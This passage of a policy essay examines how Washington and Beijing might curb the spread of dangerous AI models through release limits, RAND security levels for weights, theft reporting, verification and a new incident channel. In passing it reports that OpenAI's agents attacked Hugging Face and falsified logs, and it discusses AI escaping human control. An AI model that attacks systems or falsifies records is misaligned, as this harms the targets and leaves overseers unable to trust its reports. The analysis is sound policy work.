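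Poorer countries would lose the most. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and 30 of those offered AI chips. Countries without these chips depend on small open models that others have trained.

Gomes proposes controlling chips instead of model weights. Processors could record or prove what they were running, and block large jobs that lacked this proof. An international body, somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear material, would oversee the system. Weights could then circulate widely.

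Gomes's evidence shows that people evade controls on things that already exist. A limit on publication works differently, because people would have to steal a file that its developer never released. Users would turn to the best model still available, but an agreement between the two main suppliers would make that model weaker than it would otherwise have been. Retraining a model of moderate size on hazardous material can also take one chip less than a day, so his chip scheme would have to apply its limit on unproven work to single chips, including millions already sold without the required feature. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older hardware. His concern about poorer countries is valid, but a capability threshold that exempted small and medium-sized models would address most of it.

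### Using the time to adapt

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, accepts that dangerous AI capabilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of any given capability keeps falling, so containing it would require increasingly intrusive government control over ordinary computing. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should watch the frontier closely enough to notice when this period begins, then use it to strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing important software.

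The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping strong models in a few hands makes society more fragile. If most products depend on a few models, a single flaw can affect all of them, and fewer people can find it. They also doubt that the model is the right place to stop misuse. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter or a bank can often stop the fraud. They would focus instead on resilience, including stronger defences outside the model, better incident reporting and wide access to AI for defenders.

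A country can carry out either proposal without anyone else's consent, which is a practical advantage over an agreement. They also help against stolen and independently developed models. The White House took a step in this direction in July 2026 with Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who run critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

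Time is the main difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models match closed ones in hacking after four to seven months, and many organisations take longer than that to repair their systems. The Greek government body that Vapor Panda attacked, for example, was apparently still using keys exposed four years earlier. Developers can give organisations a longer buffer by agreeing to wait before they publish. Toner's argument is therefore compatible with a temporary limit on release, even though she rejects containing capabilities indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that temporary limits tend to become permanent because officials who control access will always find a reason to extend them. A fixed expiry date would partly address this objection.

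Delaying a model's public release works for hacking capabilities because defenders can use the time to fix most of the flaws that the model finds, so its eventual release does less harm. For biological threats, DNA screening and better detection of outbreaks would lower the risk, but people would still be vulnerable to a new pathogen when the delay ended. If a model could guide a novice through making such a pathogen, the two governments would need a permanent limit on its release, or proof that the developer had left the dangerous knowledge out from the start.

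## Agreed security for models that are not released

If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep the most dangerous models unpublished, the weights would stay on the developers' computers, and thieves would have more reason to steal them. A limit on publication therefore requires good security for the unpublished models. The two governments could agree to raise that security in both countries, but this would be difficult because each employs spies who would like to get into the other's laboratories.

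### What the two powers could agree

The main rule would be a minimum level of security that rises with what a model can do. Google DeepMind already matches RAND's security levels to dangerous abilities in its own policy, and the two governments could do the same for all their developers. They might require SL3, which should stop criminal gangs, for any model that can carry out a whole network attack by itself. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would need a higher level. Outsiders can't download a closed model to test it, so each government would have to accept the other's test results or test the model through its developer's service. The second option would not work for a model that the developer uses only internally.

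A second rule could limit how many copies of the weights exist and where they are kept. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one data centre. If the sites are independent, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 33% with 20 sites and 6% with three. The real difference would be smaller, since one administrator's stolen password may give access to every site. Developers would object, because they spread a popular model over many data centres to have enough chips to serve their customers.

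The two governments could also work together to catch people who steal models. They have no extradition treaty, so each would mostly have to seize servers and make arrests on its own territory, using evidence from the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions a partial precedent, Sino-American agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. This cooperation would work against ordinary criminals, but Beijing is unlikely to help catch a China-linked group such as Vapor Panda, and Washington would not help catch NSA hackers.

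Finally, the two sides could exchange security information, such as designs for hardware that keeps model weights encrypted or warnings about a gang's methods. American officials have disagreed about sharing such information since nuclear weapons first had locks.

### Reporting a theft

Some developers already have to report stolen weights to their own authorities, and others soon will. GCSP lists California's SB 53, which requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and allows about 72 hours for reporting. Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. The GCSP article proposes a common definition of an incident that would include any unauthorised removal of weights, with a deadline of about 72 hours everywhere.

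California's law falls well short of that proposal. It counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results, so a developer that discovers its weights were secretly copied need not report the theft as one if nobody was hurt. When it must report, the developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. A thief could sell the weights many times before either deadline.

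These laws also don't require anyone to tell a foreign government about a theft. Under an agreement, the national authority would do so, perhaps through the incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026. It could state what the model can do and how large the file is without explaining how the thief got in. The other government could then warn hosting companies, watch criminal markets and speed up repairs of the kinds of flaws that the model is good at finding.

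A government that suspects its rival of stealing a model may hesitate to report the theft, because the rival's spies would learn that they had been detected. If the agreement excused such cases, a government could justify any failure to report by claiming that it had suspected the rival. A simpler rule would require governments to report every confirmed theft of a model above a set capability level, without naming a suspect. Governments would probably still break this rule sometimes, partly because the rival would learn of a stolen copy that its agencies might buy. They would have the strongest reason to comply if a gang had stolen a model that could help start a pandemic.

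### Non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to combine shared security with continuing rivalry between the great powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to compete and deter each other, but also to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They propose doing this through compute security, information security and safeguards in the models.

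Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Officers would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. Officials would also check the disposal of old chips. Chips could estimate their position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. They would stop working if they crossed a forbidden border or failed to renew a digital authorisation. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that if the United States treats chips like weapons-grade uranium, China will do the same. They point to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons material in Russia after the Soviet collapse.

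The tracking system needs China's cooperation, but China has reason to hesitate because the system would also help enforce an embargo against it. The paper's own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. China could still track chips on its own territory to keep them from terrorists, but it is much less likely to accept American chips that an American authority can switch off. Compute security also does little to stop a thief who already has the weights, since two servers are enough to run a model as large as K3.

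Information security protects the weights and the research behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to give as few employees as possible access to the weights and to watch for disloyal ones. Governments would require break-in tests, help vet staff and share intelligence about hackers. A developer could even announce, truthfully or not, that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, to deter thieves from using them. Rival states would need to agree to little beyond a joint ban on publishing any model with the skill of an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing such a model could be far worse than its theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then obtain it.

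The safeguards include trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal activity relates to weapons. Developers would check customers' identities and give verified virologists more access than anonymous users. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would bear part of the liability for serious misuse. Each state can adopt these measures without the other's help. But the measures offer little protection if someone steals the weights, so they depend on good information security.

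### How security conflicts with spying and sabotage

The plan's deterrence depends on weak security. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a state to disable a rival's AI project if the project threatens to give the rival control over everyone else or to escape human control. They argue that neither side will attempt such a project because each knows the other would disable it. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and say they are describing it rather than recommending attacks.

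A state would begin with espionage to find out what its rival is building. It could then steal weights or sabotage a training run, which is easy to disguise because training often goes wrong by itself. It would then move to more open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, missile strikes on data centres. According to the paper, a spy needs only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service, to watch the AI projects at most companies.

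A minimum security standard that stopped every thief would also stop these spies and some of the saboteurs. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore reject "superpower-proof" security and recommend enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders. They also argue that complete protection could take years, would mean moving staff to an isolated site, and would drive out many foreign researchers. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of researchers are Chinese nationals.

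Spies want to find out whether a rival is close to a dangerous advantage, and they also want to copy its technology. An agreement could partly meet the first need through inspections or exchanges of test results, but no safety agreement would offer the technology itself. Copying helps the side that is behind more, so if both countries' laboratories became impenetrable, China would probably lose more than the United States. Beijing might ask for something in return, such as access to chips. American agencies would also lose something, because Chinese developers have begun to withhold their strongest models and spying may be the only way to learn about them.

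The conflict is smaller for some protective measures than for others. The table gives the likely effect of four of them.

| Measure | Theft of weights | Spying on staff and plans | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow outgoing connections | Much harder over a network | Little effect | Little effect |
| Fewer copies and sites | Harder | Little effect | Easier, since there are fewer targets |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Harder for insiders | Harder | Harder for insiders |
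| Fully isolated networks | Much harder | Much harder | Hacking is much harder, but attacks on power and cooling remain possible |

Two governments that wanted to protect weights while keeping the threat of sabotage as a deterrent could start with the first two measures, because a spy could still read employees' messages and a saboteur could still cut off a data centre's cooling. Fully isolated networks, which RAND's SL5 requires, would bring the two aims into real conflict. That conflict matters only to people who think the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, since those who think it more likely to start a war would want it weakened.

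### A floor that stops criminals but not states

A middle level on RAND's security scale might satisfy both governments. SL3 is aimed at criminals and insiders. SL4 should also stop routine operations by leading cyber powers, but only SL5 should stop their top-priority operations.

SL3 is close to what Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, and it would be a real improvement, since most frontier laboratories had probably not fully reached it by 2026. It is also the easiest level for great powers to agree on, because it would barely hinder their espionage.

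But it doesn't fit their own definition of a rogue actor, which includes small pariah states. They note that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Hackers that good could probably get past defences designed to stop a criminal gang, so SL3 would leave the weights open to a state that the policy is supposed to exclude.

Intelligence services can also lose what they hold, as the NSA did with its Windows attack tool. If a service steals a model's weights, criminals can steal them from that service as well as from the developer. If each holder has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the risk of at least one leak is 2% with the developer alone and about 11% once five intelligence services have copies too. No government will list a site for inspection if it holds a stolen model, so the security floor would not cover these copies.

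AI is also making break-ins cheaper. In RAND's classification, a routine state operation costs up to $10 million, ten times the limit for an operation by a criminal syndicate. If AI halves the cost of a given attack every year, which is only an assumption, a syndicate could afford what is now a $10 million operation in a little over three years. The governments would then have to raise the minimum security standard to keep the same criminals out.

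SL4 looks like the better target for models that could help cause a catastrophe. It should stop criminals and most hackers from smaller states, and it would end routine spying on the weights by the great powers. A great power could still mount an exceptional operation, costing up to $1 billion on RAND's scale, against a project it feared. The deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe depends much more on that option than on routine spying. However, no developer is known to have reached SL4, so a sensible agreement might require SL3 at once and SL4 by a fixed date for any model above a set level of biological ability.

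A minimum security standard would not stop a developer from exceeding it, and since June 2026 American officials have been under presidential instructions to help companies prevent theft. To keep espionage possible, the two powers would also have to agree on a maximum. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest an understanding, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles, that neither side will fortify its data centres against attack. But it is hard to imagine a government extending this to computer security and telling its own companies to stay open to foreign spies. Both powers may therefore lose much of this intelligence with or without an agreement, which makes the loss a weaker reason to refuse one.

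### Showing that weights are well guarded

Coe and Vaynman, who studied the superpowers' collusion against nuclear proliferation, argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. This problem is unusually bad for model security, because inspectors have to check how well a state keeps a secret. There are four main ways to do this.

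| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attack tests | Whether a skilled team can steal a file | Companies already buy such tests, but rival states have no agreed version | Working ways into the laboratory |
| Declared facilities | Where the developer says it keeps the weights | Could begin quickly for large sites | A list of targets, but few details of the defences |
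| Hardware attestation | That a machine runs approved software and keeps the weights encrypted | Some current chips have the basic features, but their resistance to a state is uncertain | Little if the design is sound, everything if it has a backdoor |
| Inspection by a trusted third party | Whether the developer follows agreed practices | Nuclear inspections offer a model, but no such body exists for AI | Layouts, equipment and security systems |

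Attack tests give the most direct evidence of security. The developer could store a dummy file the size of the real weights, with a secret phrase inside, and the testers would succeed by producing the phrase. The other government would learn only whether the testers had succeeded. But the testers would learn how to break in, so neither side would let the other's citizens test its systems. Each state would probably have to use its own testers, with neutral observers to confirm that they had really tried.

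Failed attacks are also weak evidence that a system is secure. If five independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, and after 20 failures it could still be about 14%. A realistic SL3 test might cost up to $1 million, so 20 could cost $20 million, which a large developer can afford. Twenty SL4 tests could cost $200 million, and a single SL5 test might cost $1 billion. Testing alone can therefore support a promise to keep out criminals, but it can hardly do so for the strongest states.

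Declaring facilities reveals much less. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and cameras can confirm that its chips haven't moved. But a copy of the weights fits on a portable drive, so even a complete list of facilities can't rule out copies elsewhere. The list would also help an attacker choose targets, although the rival's intelligence agencies probably already know about the largest sites.

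With hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the weights, but the signature doesn't show whether an administrator has taken a bribe. Nvidia's H100 already has related features, which companies use to protect their data from the owners of machines they rent. However, Bucknall and colleagues call hardware methods for verifying the use of computing power "nascent" and say that they would have to withstand physical tampering.

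Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a state could hide a backdoor in a jointly developed verification system and then pretend to comply. They suggest developing the system in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This makes sense for software but helps less with chips, because a state would still have to trust that the factory had followed the published design.

They suggest that outside experts could inspect a laboratory's protections without access to the weights, as nuclear inspectors check safeguards. The governments could borrow from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. Laboratory inspectors might likewise follow an agreed checklist and report only whether the developer passed. They would still notice things that weren't on the list, such as which security products the developer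 uses.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an AI inspector that would examine code on site and give only a verdict. Unlike a human inspector, it could forget everything else it had seen. Its proponents call this idea speculative. OpenAI's agents falsified logs in the attack on Hugging Face, so a developer might also not want a similar system inside its best-protected building.

The most practical start would be to combine a confidential list of sites, inspections by people both sides accept, and each state's own attack tests to check whether developers meet SL3. A government could then be reasonably confident that the other's developers took security seriously, though it could not be sure that no employee had recently copied the weights.

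### What rivals can safely discuss

Bucknall and colleagues considered whether technical cooperation in four areas of AI safety would advance dangerous abilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judged verification research and writing shared protocols to be less risky than building joint infrastructure or developing tests of models. Verification research mostly confirms what a developer already claims, and protocols mostly record what everyone knows. But a rival that helped develop a method for testing hacking ability could learn how to get more of that ability out of its own models.

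They list standards for protecting weights among the suitable protocols. Countries already cooperate on standards for encryption equipment through the International Organization for Standardization, while keeping their own designs secret. Rivals could similarly agree on requirements for secure chips and storage systems without revealing how their own work. States sometimes shape such standards to favour their own companies. The assessment rests on argument rather than experiments. One of its lead authors also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists and so has a stake in cooperation.

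*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a RAND commentary from January 2025, is more cautious. It advises Washington to favour non-technical subjects, such as risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting, because safety research can improve a rival's products. The training that makes a model follow instructions, for instance, also makes it more useful. Better safety techniques may also encourage a country to move faster on AI. The commentary concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

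Theft notices fit this advice well. RAND points out that all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from Chinese experience. Sharing protective know-how fits less clearly. Teaching a developer to guard its weights doesn't make its models more capable, which removes the commentary's main worry. But the "seatbelts and brakes" objection still applies, because a government with secure laboratories may feel safer building models it would otherwise have avoided.

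### The precedent of nuclear locks

Both papers draw on a Cold War example, the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without authorisation from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States developed it because it was worried about its own weapons in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, officials wanted to guard against "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy halted the spread of weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install the locks. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he decided to buy them for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those meant for American forces.

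In the early 1960s the United States also shared basic lock designs with the Soviet Union. Both countries had reason to fear an unauthorised launch, and Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. RAND attributes part of the success to earlier contact between American and Soviet experts. There had been little such contact with China and Pakistan, which hindered sharing. American officials also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness.

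The example supports talking early and sharing simple principles, but it is a poor guide to setting a strong minimum standard for security. A lock on a Soviet warhead did not stop American spies from counting warheads or protect Soviet missiles from attack. Good protection for a model's weights can hinder both espionage and sabotage, so a state gives up more by helping a rival with it. An owner would also notice a missing warhead, but a developer may never notice that a file has been copied, so it needs to prevent copying as well as unauthorised use.

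In a closer equivalent for AI, a developer could store the weights only in encrypted form, on chips that decrypt them after two officials have entered separate codes. Someone who copied the file without the codes could not use it. American experts could explain the principle to their Chinese counterparts without disclosing any developer's codes or hardware. The details of how to protect such a system against an intelligence service are more sensitive, and the United States would probably keep them secret.

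## Dialogue, parallel restraint or treaty

American experts could describe a lock for nuclear weapons to Soviet experts without either government promising anything. A limit on publishing models, or a minimum level of security, would require more from both Washington and Beijing. Supporters of cooperation on AI between the two disagree about how much the governments should promise each other and whether the talks should cover open-weight models.

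### Three forms of coordination

In an exchange of practices, each government tells the other what it knows about a risk and how it manages that risk, but neither promises to change what it does. In parallel restraint, each government limits itself for its own reasons and would keep its limit even if the other dropped theirs, though the two may announce their limits together. With reciprocal commitments, each government accepts a limit because the other does, can check whether the other is complying, and can respond if it isn't. A treaty is the most formal kind of reciprocal commitment, but an unsigned understanding between two leaders would also count if it had these features.

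| Form | Against open release | Against theft | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of practices | Helps testers recognise a dangerous model before its developer publishes it | Spreads good security practice and warnings about thieves | A government listens and lets the developer publish anyway, or keeps back the information that matters |
| Parallel restraint | Stops releases that a government already thinks would harm its own country | Each government makes its own developers guard their weights | A government changes its mind and owes its rival no explanation |
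| Reciprocal commitments with checks | Can also stop releases that a state would gain from if it acted alone | Can set a shared security standard and require notice of thefts | Negotiations take too long, or a state cheats where nobody can see |

Exchange can reduce the spread of dangerous models only indirectly. Suppose American testers showed their Chinese counterparts how a model like Kimi K3 gets through a company's network. Beijing might decide that publishing a stronger successor would endanger Chinese companies, and hold it back out of self-interest. The exchange would then lead to parallel restraint. But if Beijing already understood the danger and still valued open release more, the demonstration would not change its decision.

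Parallel restraint needs no inspectors and can start at once. It comes most naturally in security, because a developer wants to protect an expensive model from theft whatever its foreign competitors do. Restraint on release works when a government expects to lose more than it gains from publication, as in the self-restraint case of the two-state game. However, each government makes that judgement alone and can change it after the next model comes out.

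Reciprocal commitments can cover the harder cases, but only if cheating is likely to come to light. Suppose a state gains g by breaking a commitment and loses L if its rival finds out. If d is the chance of detection, the state does better to comply when

d × L > g.

If L is four times g, the chance of detection has to be above 25%. That chance is close to 100% for a published model, because anyone can download the file. It is probably far lower when an intelligence service quietly passes stolen weights to a friendly hacking group. The same penalty might therefore deter a forbidden release but not a secret transfer, which makes release the easier subject for a binding deal.

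### Disagreement over the scope of the talks

Mark MacCarthy and the technology consultant Carl Schonander argued in detail for exchange alone in a July 2026 Brookings commentary. They want government specialists from both countries to meet often and compare how they test models before release, keep them inside safe environments and make them do what users intend. They list only three kinds of risk, which are hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. They would not seek a binding treaty "or even shared norms", though they accept that informal understandings might emerge.

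They would keep limits on open models off the agenda because Beijing would see American pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese companies, which have used open release to embed their models at home and abroad. Washington would also be asking China to limit open models while its own policy encourages them. They would still have the experts work together on making open models harder to misuse, which they call an unsolved technical problem. MacCarthy objects to bargaining with China over restrictions, but not to restrictions as such, and has argued elsewhere that the American government's own risk review should cover open-weight models.

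The first reason has weakened since July. In October, China proposed export controls on attack technologies, and some Chinese developers have begun to withhold weights or reduce their models' hacking abilities. American officials could now ask how China intends to apply its own rules, which is much less provocative than asking whether it will adopt American ones. The second reason still holds because the United States has no release limit of its own to offer.

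Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a co-author of the study of Chinese views on AI risk discussed earlier, favours "parallel" discussions and actions. As MacCarthy and Schonander explain it, each country would test its models and restrain its developers for its own reasons, not just because the other had agreed to do the same. They also endorse the agenda of the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, who want the two countries to develop a shared understanding of risk and compare ways of reducing it. That shared understanding would support parallel action, because a government will limit itself voluntarily only if it believes the danger is real.

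Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has written that the talks should go further and aim for safety agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development somewhat, in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter technology export controls to preserve the American lead, and would keep them out of the safety talks. The industry analyst Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control either, but thinks the two governments could set up a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. His list includes AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, model theft and use by non-state actors, so it comes closest to addressing the spread of dangerous capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much of the next phase. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further than either man's proposal.

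Triolo's red line on model theft would probably have to exempt the two governments' own spies, but a rule that covered only criminals would still be useful.

Chinese officials have spoken in broad terms. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026) reports that Ambassador Xie Feng, at a dinner in New York nine days earlier, called the two countries' joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable. Neither remark specifies a limit on publication. Beijing has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which would be much wider than a bilateral dialogue and fits badly with Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation".

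Chinese scholars are more direct about what worries them. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). That fairly describes McGuire's programme. An American may see no conflict between restricting chips and cooperating on safety, but a Chinese official can reasonably ask whether a "modest" limit on development would leave China permanently behind.

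Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's CISS told The Straits Times that the talks' success would depend on whether earlier agreements became working arrangements (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He added that summits are valuable when they create institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents.

### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

American and Chinese officials had already held talks in Geneva in May 2024, mainly on military uses of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted towards politics and trade. They conclude that both sides should send senior officials as well as real experts. That would probably help,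 but China may have chosen its delegation because it wanted to talk about trade, in which case better-matched teams would not have solved the problem.

The best example of parallel restraint came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi each said that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides negotiated when and how to announce this policy, but not whether to follow it. Each government had its own reasons for the policy and did not make it depend on the other's.

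This promise was unusually easy to make because no company would have earned money by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Chinese companies do, however, gain customers and influence by publishing strong models. The nuclear promise is also hard to check. A similar statement might work for biology. Each government would affirm that no developer should publish a model able to guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen. Neither country would lose much business, and researchers could test any published model. A statement about hacking would be much easier to abandon because the benefits of release are larger.

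At the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent said that the United States and China would "set up a protocol" on best practices so that non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models". A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue", which is a looser arrangement. The Greek business site Insider.gr went further than either man, reporting in *Μπέσεντ: Συνομιλούμε με Κίνα γιατί είμαστε στην πρώτη γραμμή της ΑΙ* that the two countries had signed a protocol, although it also quoted Bessent speaking of one they were going to create.

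In the same interview, Bessent said constructive talks were possible because the United States was in the lead, and that he doubted they would be happening if China were far ahead. If he is right, the American lead makes Washington more willing to talk, but it does not make Beijing more willing to accept limits that would preserve that lead.

### Two texts about one channel

The first round of the new dialogue took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. They spent several hours at JPMorgan's headquarters discussing AI, tariffs and critical minerals, according to *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, including those affecting national security. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026)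 reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the US-China trade consultation mechanism.

The two delegations were better matched in rank than in Geneva, but economic officials led both. The other negotiators 聯合新聞網 names, Jamieson Greer and Li Chenggang, also work on trade. Technical experts may also have taken part, but the talks fell short of the regular meetings of specialists that MacCarthy and Schonander recommended. Holding AI talks inside trade talks also tempts negotiators to trade safety measures for chips. This had apparently not happened by then, since Greer said the AI discussion had not covered American export controls.

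Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House published its account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are almost identical. In both, the governments establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up a channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses AI, and it expects the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November.

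Neither passage mentions weights, open release, theft or non-state actors, so the texts that the two governments published in September leave out the purpose Bessent had announced in May. Both governments have separately expressed fear of dangerous capabilities spreading, most recently when China's commerce ministry defended its draft export controls in October, but they have made no joint commitment to prevent it. They agreed to an exchange and promised to set up one mechanism for it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

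### What the channel is for

Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. That would suit an accident such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents better than the spread of open models. If a criminal gang uses a downloaded Chinese model against an American hospital, Beijing may know nothing about it. The channel would be more useful for the theft of a closed model, because the developer's government might hear of it first, but neither government has publicly said that the channel covers theft.

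As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly which incidents they would report through the channel, who would staff it or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

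A warning also has to be believable. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Washington then reports an accident. If it would always send that message after a real accident, and would send it with probability s after an attack, Beijing should put the chance of an accident at

1 / (1 + s).

If Washington would always claim an accident, s is 1 and the chance stays at 50%, so Beijing learns nothing from the message. If Washington would lie only one time in five, the chance rises to 83%. Even an exchange without commitments therefore needs some means of checking. Sharing logs that Chinese experts could examine would make lying harder and the warning more useful, but it might also expose how the company's systems work.

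Reports differ on whether the channel exists yet. etnet wrote on 11 November, after a speech by Bessent, that the two sides had already set it up. In Reuters' account of the same speech, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said only that they had agreed to establish it. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times described only an agreement in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. The cautious versions seem safer, since neither government has announced that the channel is open.

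### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander proposed. It is also the part of the American agenda most relevant to open models, because a government can hardly act on a worrying test result if its developers publish models before testing them. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing as a topic, according to EconoTimes.

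On 16 November, Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beijing's official account of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip dispute. This gives some support to the view that the two subjects can stay separate, at least while both presidents want a friendly summit.

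The reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC after the meeting, not from an official text. The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents it as an agreement, but Trump said that both leaders thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". When asked what this meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. The Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which relies on Reuters, gives the same exchange.

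Trump went a little further at the White House the next day, announcing that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as quoted in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no content, date or method. "Joint" could mean rules that each side accepts because the other does, or two national policies announced together. A binding arrangement looks unlikely, because he said in his speech at the Shenzhen summit that he would not permit rules that "control or stifle" AI.

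On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's foreign ministry said in its account that AI should remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The American version would be broader than the nuclear statement of 2024, but it is less well supported, because in 2024 both leaders affirmed the same principle. It also leaves unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike.

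### What operates

| Subject | What officials announced | What both governments confirmed | What is known to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Humans will keep control | The same principle | Each state's own policy, without checks |
| Keeping models from non-state actors, May 2026 | A "protocol", according to Bessent | A dialogue between the governments | No known protocol |
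| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Regular talks on risks and benefits | The dialogue, in separate texts | One round, in September |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Prompt warnings of serious incidents | An agreement to establish it | No public threshold, staff or procedure |
| Military operations, November 2026 | A human in every major operation, according to Bessent | Only that AI should stay under human control | No known rules or checks |
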